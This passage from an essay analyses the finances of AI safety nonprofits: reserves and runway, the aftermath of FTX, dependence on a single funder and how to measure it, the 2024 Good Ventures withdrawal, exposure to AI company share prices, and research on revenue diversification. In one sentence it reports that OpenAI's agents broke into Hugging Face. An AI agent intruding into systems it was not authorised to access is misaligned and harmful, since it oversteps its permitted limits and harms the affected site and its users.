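A long runway also helps in years when nothing goes wrong. A commenter on SoGive's rating pointed out that a mid-career person with a family may not move for a job at a group with a short runway. SoGive answered that a charity could better reassure that person by setting aside money for their next three years of salary, which SoGive wouldn't count as reserves. In an earlier appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said a longer runway would leave it freer to take risks. In its reply to SoGive, the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that organizations working on long-term problems need a strong financial base.

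Another worry is that savings put donors off. Calabrese (2011), in *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?*, noted that donors, watchdogs and policy makers voice concern about wealthy nonprofits, even though research shows that reserves help programs continue through downturns. SoGive's rating reflects this concern, but its threshold is 18 months, three times the upper end of the usual three-to-six-month advice, and it ignores money for which the charity has even a non-binding plan. A young group with six months of expenses in reserve is unlikely to be penalized by such a rule. Some critics also suspect that managers will waste spare money on themselves, but Calabrese's 2018 study found no evidence of this.

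The hardest objection to answer is that young groups can't build reserves even if they want to. A grant that covers exactly one year's budget leaves nothing to save, and a group can't move restricted money into an emergency fund without the funder's permission. If the example organization could save 10% of its $1.2 million budget each year, it would need five years to put aside six months of expenses. Many AI safety groups are younger than that. Groups in other fields have the same difficulty. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on community-based brain injury associations across Canada* found that smaller associations were more likely to lose funding in the pandemic, and that many lacked the staff and long-term funding to plan for a crisis.

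Funders could help grantees build reserves by letting them save some of each grant, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *It's time to end nonprofits' hand-to-mouth way of life* proposes. Until they do, a young group can keep the cost of closing low. A monthly lease is more expensive than a two-year one, but it leaves less to pay if the group closes. Waiting to hire until the money arrives also reduces what the group would owe.

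For a young AI safety group with one main funder, a sensible target seems to be a reserve that covers the time it would need to find another funder, plus wind-down costs. With the four months assumed earlier, that is five and a half months of spending, near the top of the usually recommended range. A two-year reserve is harder to justify unless the work takes years or the group would be very hard to rebuild.

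### What AI safety organizations do

In public appeals from 2024 to 2026, organizations reported having enough money to last from a few weeks to about three years. These appeals aren't a representative sample, because well-funded groups have little reason to publish their finances. Groups that need donations also have a reason to stress how urgent their situation is.

MIRI has the most ambitious reserve target of these organizations, at two years of spending. It had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but canceled it after finding that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). A year later it was $6 million short of two years' spending at its planned 2026 budget, so it asked for that amount. It didn't yet know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, partly because that depended on funding.

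MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves had roughly tripled and it could hire much more confidently. At $8 million a year, those reserves would probably last around three years. MIRI's earlier savings didn't put off these two donors, but most groups can't expect a $10 million gift.

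The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months of reserves. In late 2025 it asked for $400,000 to expand while keeping to that target. A 12-month target doubles what a group must raise in a new hire's first year. If the salary is $150,000, the group has to raise $300,000, half to pay the salary and half to keep its reserve at 12 months.

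Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, gave donors dates instead of a reserve target. Its *2025 Fundraiser* said that the group had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $3.9 million to fund a larger budget and extend its runway to June 2027; a more basic request was for $2.4 million. Forethought's leader expected that the group might find more good researchers than it could afford. Publishing a date makes it easier for donors to see what would happen without their donations, and for staff to know how long their jobs are funded.

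Other groups publicly asked for money when they had very little time left. In 2025 Apart Research tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, this would pay for about 12 months, with nearly three quarters going to eight full-time staff. The group said it might have to close or shrink drastically, but it had also planned for raising only $500,000, which would pay for about six months. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, wrote that the center would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days.

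Apart's leaders were unusually open about what had gone wrong. The group had done better than its last Long-Term Future Fund grant required, so it was confident of getting another. It was one of the highest-rated applicants, but the fund was short of money and couldn't afford a grant as large as Apart wanted. Apart had also planned its growth assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. In hindsight, its leaders thought they should have kept track of their funders' finances and perhaps stayed at their mid-2024 size for longer. They called the public campaign part of their contingency plan and admitted they could have started it earlier.

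This is a common way to overestimate runway. Apart's record made a grant seem likely, so Apart counted it even though no one had promised it. The equivalent in the example above would be a fifth line in the table, above the 17 months, for a renewal the organization expected.

Lightcone came closest to publishing a closing plan. In December 2025 it had less than a month of runway and told donors what it would do at different totals:

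- With about $2 million, it would carry on as before, take on at least one more major project and hire one or two people.
- With about $1.4 million, it would survive by mortgaging the building it owned, at a cost of roughly $70,000 a year in interest and some lost income.
- With less than that, and no firm promise of more, it expected to shut down, sell Lighthaven and find a good home for the writing on LessWrong.

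The page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, just $57,155 above the level at which the organization had expected to close. Donors could also give in other ways, so the true margin may have been larger.

Thresholds like these show donors what the next dollar would pay for and make it harder for leaders to put off a painful decision. But a threshold for shutting down works only if the organization reaches it with enough money to close properly. Lightcone could count on selling a valuable property, though a sale might take months. Most small groups own nothing comparable, and the appeals don't seem to give figures for wind-down costs. A useful written plan would set a bank balance at which hiring stops, a lower one at which layoffs begin, and a final one reserved for closing.

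### How much of this came from FTX

Very few groups say they changed their reserves because of FTX. The clearest example of a group explicitly tying a financial decision to the collapse is ARC, which chose to leave its FTX grant unspent. But ARC did this because of a particular debt it felt it owed, not because it had a new policy on how much to save.

MIRI's large reserves come from gifts it received in 2020 and 2021, before the Future Fund existed. It said it set a two-year target so that it could hire, start long projects and spend less time fundraising, which are ordinary reasons for a nonprofit to save. The Center on Long-Term Risk stated its 12-month target without connecting it to FTX. Apart blamed its own forecasts and slow replies from funders. There is little public evidence of a general shift toward larger reserves after 2022, though founders may well have become more careful without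 writing about it.

The collapse probably made some groups' reserves smaller. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds estimation tools, had at one point raised about 24% of the lower estimate of its needs for 2025. Its representative said it had a few months of reserves to spend if necessary and was talking to one donor, but didn't want to depend on that donor too much. A commenter replied that less runway made sense after the events of the previous two years.

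Lightcone is the clearest case. Habryka's first offer to the FTX estate would have used up most of its savings, and the eventual settlement also reduced its later income. Under the arrangement that helped pay for the settlement, Jaan Tallinn expected to give Lightcone only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. If the fund recommended $800,000, Lightcone would get $400,000, so it would still be paying for the 2022 collapse out of grants meant for 2025 or later.

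## Single-funder dependence and how to measure it

An organization depends on a single funder if losing that funder would force it to close or cut its core work because nobody else would fill the gap in time. Lightcone survived its settlement with the FTX estate because other backers advanced it money. The funder's share of income is easy to look up and often used to judge dependence, but it is an unreliable measure, since a group can be fairly safe with most of its money coming from one funder or close to closing when that share is less than half.

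### Two groups lose their largest funder

Suppose two groups each spend $100,000 a month and bring in the same amount. Group A gets 80% of its income from one funder and has two years of cash. Group B gets 40% from one funder and has two months of cash.

| If the largest funder leaves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly shortfall | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Time until the cash runs out | 30 months | 5 months |
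| The same, after keeping $150,000 for wind-down costs | 28 months | About 5 weeks |

When income matched spending before the loss, there is a shortcut:

months until the cash runs out = months of cash ÷ share of income lost

If it takes four months to find a new funder, as in the earlier runway example, Group B has to start cutting almost at once, while Group A has two years to spare. But Group A eventually has to replace $960,000 a year, twice as much as Group B, and if nobody offers that money, it will be left with a fifth of its old budget. So cash matters more than the funder's share over the next year, but less over the next five.

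What the lost money paid for also matters, because a program can depend on one funder even when the organization as a whole does not. The Equal Justice Initiative got less than a quarter of its budget from the JEHT Foundation but was counting on JEHT for most of one program's funding.

The hardest part of measuring dependence is judging whether other funders would replace a lost grant. ARC could set its FTX grant aside because it had other willing supporters. A group with the same finances but work that was less popular with funders might have closed.

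### The effective number of funders

Outsiders can rarely see a group's cash or guess who would rescue it, but they can often find out who funds it. The effective number of funders turns those income shares into a single figure:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared income shares)

For a group that gets 70% of its income from one funder and 10% from each of three others, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.52, and 1 ÷ 0.52 is about 1.9, so the group's income is about as concentrated as if it came from two equal funders.

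The sum is the chance, here 52%, that two of the group's dollars picked at random came from the same funder. With four equal funders, the chance would be 25% and the effective number of funders would be four. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

While one funder provides 70% of a group's funding, the effective number can't get much above two, however many other donors the group has. If the last 30% came from thirty donors giving 1% each, the effective number would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0.

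The basic formula treats funders as unrelated, but funders whose wealth, advisers or views come from the same source are likely to cut back at the same time. If one of the 10% funders would always fall with the 70% funder, it makes sense to count them as one funder with 80%. The effective number of funders is then 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

Two funders' giving often rises and falls together only partly. One can account for this by taking the sum of squared shares and adding, for each pair of funders, twice the product of their shares multiplied by a correlation between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (they always rise and fall together). Investors measure portfolio risk in much the same way.

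| The 70-10-10-10 group | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All four funders are unrelated | 1.9 |
| One small funder has a correlation of 0.5 with the large one | 1.7 |
| One small funder always falls with the large one | 1.5 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | 1.3 |
| All four always fall together | 1.0 |

Nobody knows these correlations well enough for the result to be precise, and the calculation assumes that each funder's giving is equally unpredictable. It still shows how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of adding funders. If every pair of funders has a correlation of 0.5, a group with a thousand funders giving equal amounts has an effective number of funders of only about two.

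Intermediaries can hide dependence on a single funder. Suppose a group gets 40% of its income from a foundation, 40% from a regranting fund and 20% from another donor. Its effective number of funders appears to be 2.8. If half of the regranting fund's money comes from the same foundation, the foundation provides 60% of the group's income, directly and indirectly, and the effective number falls to 2.3.

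### Ways to lose a funder

Future Fund grantees lost their funder through fraud, but most funders that leave are honest and still have money.

| Cause | Case | Warning | Money already paid | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | FTX in 2022, Madoff in 2008 | Days | An estate may reclaim it | Mostly unaffected, unless the same fraud hit them |
| Fall in wealth | Open Philanthropy in 2022 | Often months, if the wealth is in public shares | Safe | Affected if they own similar assets |
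| Change of priorities | Good Ventures in 2024 | As much as the funder chooses to give | Safe | Affected if they share advisers or views |
| Quarrel | Moskovitz and OpenAI | The grantee can often see it coming | Usually safe | May ask what went wrong |
| Political pressure | Attacks on AI safety donors in 2025 | Hard to predict | Usually safe | Affected if critics attack donors as a group |

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Dustin Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early days but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. OpenAI went on to find investors, but a small nonprofit that falls out with its main funder can't do that. It may therefore avoid saying or doing things that could start a quarrel, so dependence can change its work while the grants are still arriving.

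The political risk has grown. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind AI safety groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2025). No AI safety funder seems to have said publicly that it left because of such attacks, but Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he felt anxious about possible retribution for his spending on national politics.

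A grantee can also run down its cash while it waits months for a renewal from a willing funder whose staff have no time to read its application. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that the organization's grantmaking in the field had depended too much on how many qualified staff it could hire. He added that when his team looked for good projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were ready to fund.

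### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. In June 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas and no longer expand into new causes by default. But it expected its total giving to keep growing.

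The cuts were small for the funder, at less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. Open Philanthropy's giving had recently passed $750 million a year, so the cuts probably came to less than $40 million. Good Ventures apologized to the affected grantees, whom it had already notified, and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

A grantee in one of those areas could lose all its funding. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund agreed to support its insect welfare work through 2026, but other projects still had no secure funding months later. Work on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, also lost access to Good Ventures funding.

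Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what it would stop funding, as the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed out. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the work. Without a list, donors who wanted to help had to ask around, as did founders deciding whether to start something in a related area.

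Good Ventures said it wanted to focus on a smaller set of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Some readers suspected this was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the dropped work. Moskovitz said he had limited energy for defending grants and found it harder to spend that energy on causes he wasn't convinced by, such as insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time.

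A grantee can't fix single-funder dependence by cutting costs or waiting for the stock market to recover. The risk remains even when the funder has plenty of money and the grantee does exactly what it promised. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote at the time that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes.

Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025, about 15 months after the withdrawal, Berger's organization announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants for work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. A group with a year of runway and no other funder would have closed by then.

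Even so, Good Ventures' exit was much gentler than the Future Fund's. Grantees heard directly from a funder that still existed, nobody asked them to return money, and Good Ventures kept funding most of what it had supported. A group with six months of cash and fairly popular work had a reasonable chance of replacing the income.

### How concentrated AI safety funding is

Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX appeared as a second large funder "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors once FTX was gone. One critic replied that treating two funders as enough had been a mistake.

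After the collapse and the 2022 rescue, AI safety relied mainly on Open Philanthropy. Berger (2024) reported in March that Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its staff and nearly doubled its annual giving in two years. These figures cover all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so they don't show how fast AI safety grants grew.

In January 2025 the career advice service 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Two months later Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, still described Good Ventures as the main funder. But Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned, so Berger's organization had begun to put more effort into advising other donors.

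The highest recent estimate is from Weiss-Blatt, whose October 2026 map of the field's money put Coefficient Giving's share at about 71%. Weiss-Blatt is a critic of these groups and their donors, and uses the concentration to argue that a small circle of rich people is behind much of the alarm about AI. Her views don't make the figure wrong, but they affect what she includes in the total. Her earlier work covered hundreds of organizations, from think tanks to groups campaigning for a moratorium on advanced AI. It also counted Bankman-Fried among the main donors, although his giving ended in 2022.

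If the new map follows the same approach, its 71% figure mixes research with advocacy and past grants with current ones, so it is a poor guide to who pays for technical safety research this year. Shares calculated from public records are also too high for any funder that publishes its grants, because anonymous gifts like the $2.9 million that MIRI received are easy to miss.

The 80,000 Hours estimate of just over 50% was for Good Ventures' money, while Weiss-Blatt's 71% was for Coefficient Giving, which now also directs money from other donors. Because the estimates measure different things, they don't show that one funder's share grew by that much in under two years. For a grantee, depending on one adviser can matter as much as depending on one donor. If five donors follow the same adviser, a bad review could lose the grantee all five.

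Both estimates still imply a very concentrated field. If one funder provides 71% of the funding, the effective number of funders is between 1.7 and 2.0, depending on how the other funders split the rest. If it provides 50%, the effective number is between 2 and 4.

These are averages for a field, so they are of little use for judging any one organization. If one funder provides 70% of the money in a field of ten equal groups, it might fund seven of them entirely and leave the other three to other donors. It might instead provide 70% of every group's budget, in which case all ten could be in trouble if it left. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, lists grants by both funder and recipient, so an outsider can now start to work out these shares, although it can't include gifts that nobody made public.

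The people who choose the grants are also few. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and soon more than $1 billion. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, Astralis Foundation. In the fall of 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures invited applications for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer (Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). A grantee that adds Astralis to its funders gains a separate source of money, but because staff move between funders, Astralis's views are not entirely independent of Coefficient Giving's.

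Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new organizations. Its *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. If it succeeds, the field will gain several groups whose first and perhaps only funder is Coefficient Giving. The Future Fund's regranting program similarly looked for people whom nobody else supported.

### Money that depends on AI companies

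The biggest change since 2022 is in the donors' assets. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, according to Jacobine's extract from the Times. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stake will go to AI safety. Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He is also the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

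Much of the new money would come from the companies and their staff. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Many employees and early investors are also committed to giving. Dina (2026) thought this could become the largest concentration of wealth close to effective altruism since FTX (*Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, holds much of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

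Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection covers every cause, not just AI safety, and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has listed. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion (Marcus, 2026, *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*).

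Stan argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. One example was Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate.

Anthropic's first two weeks of trading showed how unstable this wealth can be. The company sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 4 December they had reached a new high of $123.20 (Terrats 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune).

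The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a 5% pledge was worth roughly $75 billion. The same pledge would have been worth about $68 billion at the November low and about $111 billion at the December high. A charity that has been promised shares shouldn't plan its budget around any of these figures.

Two weeks of trading is weak evidence of long-run performance. But Terrats also pointed out that 11 of the 15 biggest American listings since 2006 were below their offer price after a year, and that Anthropic gets nearly a quarter of its revenue from two customers. An AI hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund's team, fell faster, losing most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*).

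A grantee's funders can therefore be less diverse than they look. Suppose a group gets 50% of its income from Coefficient Giving, 20% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 20% from Anthropic employees and 10% from a family foundation with no AI shares. Its effective number of funders is 2.9. If the first three always cut back together, the number falls to 1.2. That assumption is too pessimistic, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and still has other wealth. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of those three, the number is 1.7.

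### If AI valuations fell by 80%

At an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asked people how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz, Tallinn, lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation were heavily exposed. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything.

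A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year. The earlier reserve example assumed a 10% yearly chance of losing the main funder for any reason, so a crash could plausibly account for half of that risk.

A crash would not necessarily end a funder's giving. A donor with half of its wealth in AI companies would lose 40% of the total if those holdings fell by 80% and everything else held its value. Open Philanthropy's assets fell in 2022, and that November it paused most new longtermist grants. By the end of January 2023, it had announced that the pause was over and its bar for grants was higher. By early 2024, its annual giving was well above the old level. But Meta's share price recovered strongly in 2023, so we don't know how a lasting loss would have affected Open Philanthropy's giving. After a crash, Anthropic employees with nearly all their savings in the company would have much less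 room to keep giving, and might also lose their jobs.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be fine for AI safety, because funding would be much less valuable in that world. If AI valuations collapse because progress has stalled, dangerous systems are probably further away, which leaves more time to prepare. On this view, AI shares are sensible for a safety donor to own, because they are worth the most when AI is advancing quickly and safety work is most urgent.

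The argument works only if valuations and progress fall together. Marcus listed several things that could hurt the companies without stopping the technology, including price wars with Chinese open-weight models, legal liability and a copyright ruling. Chen raised the possibility that a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a competitor. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002 while internet use kept growing. If half of all crashes were like that, AI safety groups would have about a 5% chance of losing much of their income within two years while they still needed it.

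The argument also works better for donors than for organizations. A donor can wait a few years and then fund whoever is around, but a research team that has broken up can't easily get back together when progress resumes, because its members will have taken other jobs.

For grantees, a crash in Anthropic's share price would be easier to live with than a fraud in most respects. They would have more warning than the eight days that people watching FTX most closely had, because anyone can follow the share price. The funders' staff would still be in their jobs and could explain which promises they could keep. Grantees would rarely have to fear clawbacks, because a donor who has lost wealth is usually still solvent.

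The crash would be worse than the FTX collapse in one way. In 2022, most of the emergency money came from Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose fortunes did not come from FTX. This time both would lose money, and so would the Anthropic employees whom grantees might ask next.

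## Whether more funders protect a young organization

A group that fears losing its main funder can save more cash or look for other funders. Nonprofit advisers often recommend spreading income over more sources, which they call revenue diversification. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Any funder may fail.
2. Funders fail at least partly independently of one another.
3. An organization can survive losing part of its income.
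4. Finding and keeping more funders costs less than the protection is worth.

A charity with hundreds of staff can usually accept all four. A group with three employees may have to close if it loses part of its funding, and fundraising may take up much of its founder's year.

### How the odds change

If each funder has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, a group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income. A group with four equal and independent funders loses all its income only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. But the chance that at least one of the four fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The average loss is 10% of income in both cases.

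AI safety funders aren't fully independent, because several of the largest hold shares in AI companies. The last column below assumes a 5% yearly chance of a crash that stops all four funders at once, and keeps each funder's total chance of failing at 10%.

| In a given year | One funder | Four independent funders | Four funders who share a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
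| Chance of losing half or more | 10% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Chance of losing anything | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| Average loss | 10% of income | 10% of income | 10% of income |

The shared risk makes a total loss about 500 times as likely as it would be with independent funders, but only half as likely as with a single funder.

The most relevant row depends on how much income a group can lose before it has to close. If it can survive losing a quarter of its income but not half, having four independent funders instead of one cuts its yearly risk of closing from 10% to 5.2%. That is a much smaller drop than the one in its risk of losing all its funding, which falls from 10% to 0.01%. If losing even a quarter would close the group, four funders make it more likely to close than one would, because the loss of any one of them is enough.

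Large organizations can usually absorb a partial loss. Human Rights First lost two funders to the Madoff fraud, laid off 11 of its 68 staff and kept operating. But a group of four that loses a quarter of its income has to let one person go, and that may be the only person who can run its experiments. Apart Research got most of its general funding from three funders, yet in 2025 it warned that it might close because one of them was short of money.

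If a group with three months of cash loses a quarter of its income, it has a year to replace it, but if it loses all of its income, it has only three months. Reserves and extra funders therefore protect a group better together than either does alone.

The table also assumes that new funders are as reliable as the old one. In 2022, AI safety groups that wanted a large funder besides Open Philanthropy would naturally have turned to FTX. Those that did got a funder that lasted nine months and then exposed them to clawbacks. Effective Ventures had many other donors and still had to repay $26.8 million. Suppose a group's only funder has a 2% chance of failing each year, and the group replaces half of its funding with money from a new funder that has a 20% chance. The group's chance of losing everything falls from 2% to 0.4%, but its average loss rises from 2% of income to 11%.

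### Evidence from other nonprofits

The large body of research on nonprofits is less helpful here than it could be, because most studies count types of revenue, such as donations, government grants and fees, and ignore how many funders provide each type. A group funded entirely by Coefficient Giving and a group funded entirely by 10,000 small donors both count as fully concentrated, because all their money comes from donations.

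In one of the largest studies of revenue diversification, Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater examined almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003. Those that relied more evenly on several sources had less volatile finances, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. In a survey of 170 organizations, Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017) found that having four or more types of revenue went with an 87% lower probability of financial vulnerability than having one (*Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa*). Some of that difference may come from good management, which makes it easier both to stay solvent and to attract a fourth type of revenue.

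Reviews that combine many studies find much weaker effects. A 2019 meta-analysis by ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager found a small positive relationship, on average, between diversification and financial health. In *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, an article for managers in Nonprofit Quarterly, they call the findings "messy and conflicting" and the arguments on each side about even. Another 2019 meta-analysis, by Lu, Lin and Wang, found that diversification had a small effect on financial vulnerability and a slightly negative one on financial capacity, according to *Financial Volatility Paradox in Philanthropic Organizations* (Hermawan, Fikri and Pituringsih, 2026).

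The results conflict partly because researchers measure different outcomes in different kinds of nonprofits. *Revenue composition and financial health*, which covers 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, found that revenue diversification harmed their finances. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences*, the Nonprofit Finance Fund studied 1,085 youth organizations and found that some diversification helped but too much added cost and complexity.

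The kind of donor may also matter more than the number of sources. Hermawan and colleagues compared the yearly growth of donations at ten Indonesian charities. Growth was much steadier at the five religious charities, which rely mainly on giving that Islam requires or encourages, than at the five secular ones (a standard deviation of 16.4% against 53.4%). Much of the gap comes from one very erratic secular charity, without which the secular average falls to 34%. The religious charities presumably also have many individual givers, so their income comes mostly from one type of giving but doesn't depend on one funder.

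The assumption that funders fail independently is weak in a recession. Choi, in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed 10,636 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and measured how far each one's revenue strayed from its own trend. Before the 2008 recession, nonprofits with more diverse revenue stayed closer to their trend. Choi found no significant benefit during or after the recession, probably because different kinds of income fell together.

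When Choi narrowed the recession to 2008 and 2009, diversification was associated with 0.156 points less volatility beforehand and 0.108 points more during it. Average volatility was about one point. Choi concludes that diversification increased volatility in those two years. But Choi's equation treats the recession's effect as a change from the earlier period, so the two figures may need to be added together, which would leave a small benefit during the recession. The nonprofit category closest to AI safety includes science and social research. In that category, diversification steadied revenue before the recession, stopped doing so during it, and made revenue less steady afterward.

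Concentrated funding looks best when judged by growth. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) found that of more than 200,000 American nonprofits founded since 1970, only 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of the 144 raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder.

Consultants at the Bridgespan Group later repeated the study for nonprofits founded since 1990 and published the results in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Of the 297 that had reached $50 million, 269 got at least 60% of their revenue from one category, and that category supplied 90% of their revenue on average. Gifts of $10,000 or more from foundations and individuals were the main category for 33 of them, up from two in the earlier study.

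Both studies look only at successful nonprofits, so they can't show how many others concentrated their revenue in the same way and then closed. They also provide little evidence about depending on a single funder. The Center for Sustainable Energy, one of the 297, gets about 80% of its revenue from state government contracts, but it works in a dozen states and could withstand losing one of them. Bridgespan's consultants warn that organizations funded by philanthropy may be vulnerable unless their donors commit for several years.

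Hardly any of this research covers organizations with only a few staff. The youth study left out groups that spent less than $1 million a year. Choi dropped nonprofits that reported in fewer than seven of the nine years, so a group that opened in 2005 and closed in 2008 isn't in the data.

*How Does Revenue Diversification Affect the Financial Health of Sustainable Entrepreneurship Organizations* (2025) examined 204 Chinese ventures with social or environmental aims, 36% of which had fewer than ten employees. Diversification helped mainly large, established, for-profit ventures, and the nonprofits showed no improvement on any of the paper's four measures. The paper also cites a study of Israeli social ventures in which early funding diversity had no significant effect on long-term growth.

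The Chinese cases aren't a random sample, and AI safety groups raise money very differently from Chinese social enterprises. But one likely explanation applies to both: larger and older organizations can hire people to manage several kinds of funding, while in a small one the founder has to do it.

A young AI safety group therefore has little reason to expect that more kinds of income will improve its finances in an ordinary year. The studies don't test what happens when an organization loses its only funder, which is what many groups feared after November 2022. The arithmetic is a better guide to that risk, as long as the group can survive losing part of its funding.

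### What another funder costs

Frumkin and Keating (2011) write in *Diversification Reconsidered* that concentrating revenue brings savings but exposes an organization to larger swings in its finances. Such savings could arise because, as Nonprofit Quarterly describes, every source of money takes staff time and attention, and skill at one kind of fundraising doesn't carry over to another. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) looked at nonprofits with several funders of the same type and suggests that this approach may suit larger organizations that can manage many relationships.

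For a small group, the main drawback of adding funders is the time it takes from the founder. If each extra funder takes four weeks a year in applications, calls and reports, going from one funder to four takes 12 weeks a year. If a year of the founder's work does $400,000 worth of good, the group loses about $92,000 of that.

In the earlier example about reserves, closing the organization would destroy $3 million worth of good. If four independent funders lower its yearly chance of closing from 10% to 5.2%, they are worth about $143,000 a year, or about $106,000 with the shared crash risk. Both figures exceed the cost of the founder's time. But for a younger group whose closure would destroy $600,000 worth of good, the same protection is worth at most $29,000 a year, less than a third of what it costs.

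These numbers are made up, but the pattern probably holds. An application takes about as long for a group of three as for a group of 30, while the group of three has much less to protect.

A group that goes from one funder to three may take on much of the extra work before it gets much of the protection. *How Does Revenue Diversification Affect the Financial Health of Sustainable Entrepreneurship Organizations* cites research by Berrett and Hung, who found that nonprofits are most efficient when their revenue is either fully concentrated or fully diverse. The same may be true of funders.

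Another funder can also discourage other donors from giving. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, feels that he has done his part, and ignores an appeal for donations. The museum makes $15 on the book and loses a $150 gift. Similarly, a large foundation grant can make an AI safety group look as though it needs no more money.

### One main funder in the first years

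A new group has good reasons to start with one main funder. The founder writes only one application and one report, and has more time for the work that will persuade later funders. A funder who knows the work well can judge a renewal quickly and is more likely to forgive a failed project. That funder may also help in a crisis, as Open Philanthropy did for its core grantees during its 2022 pause.

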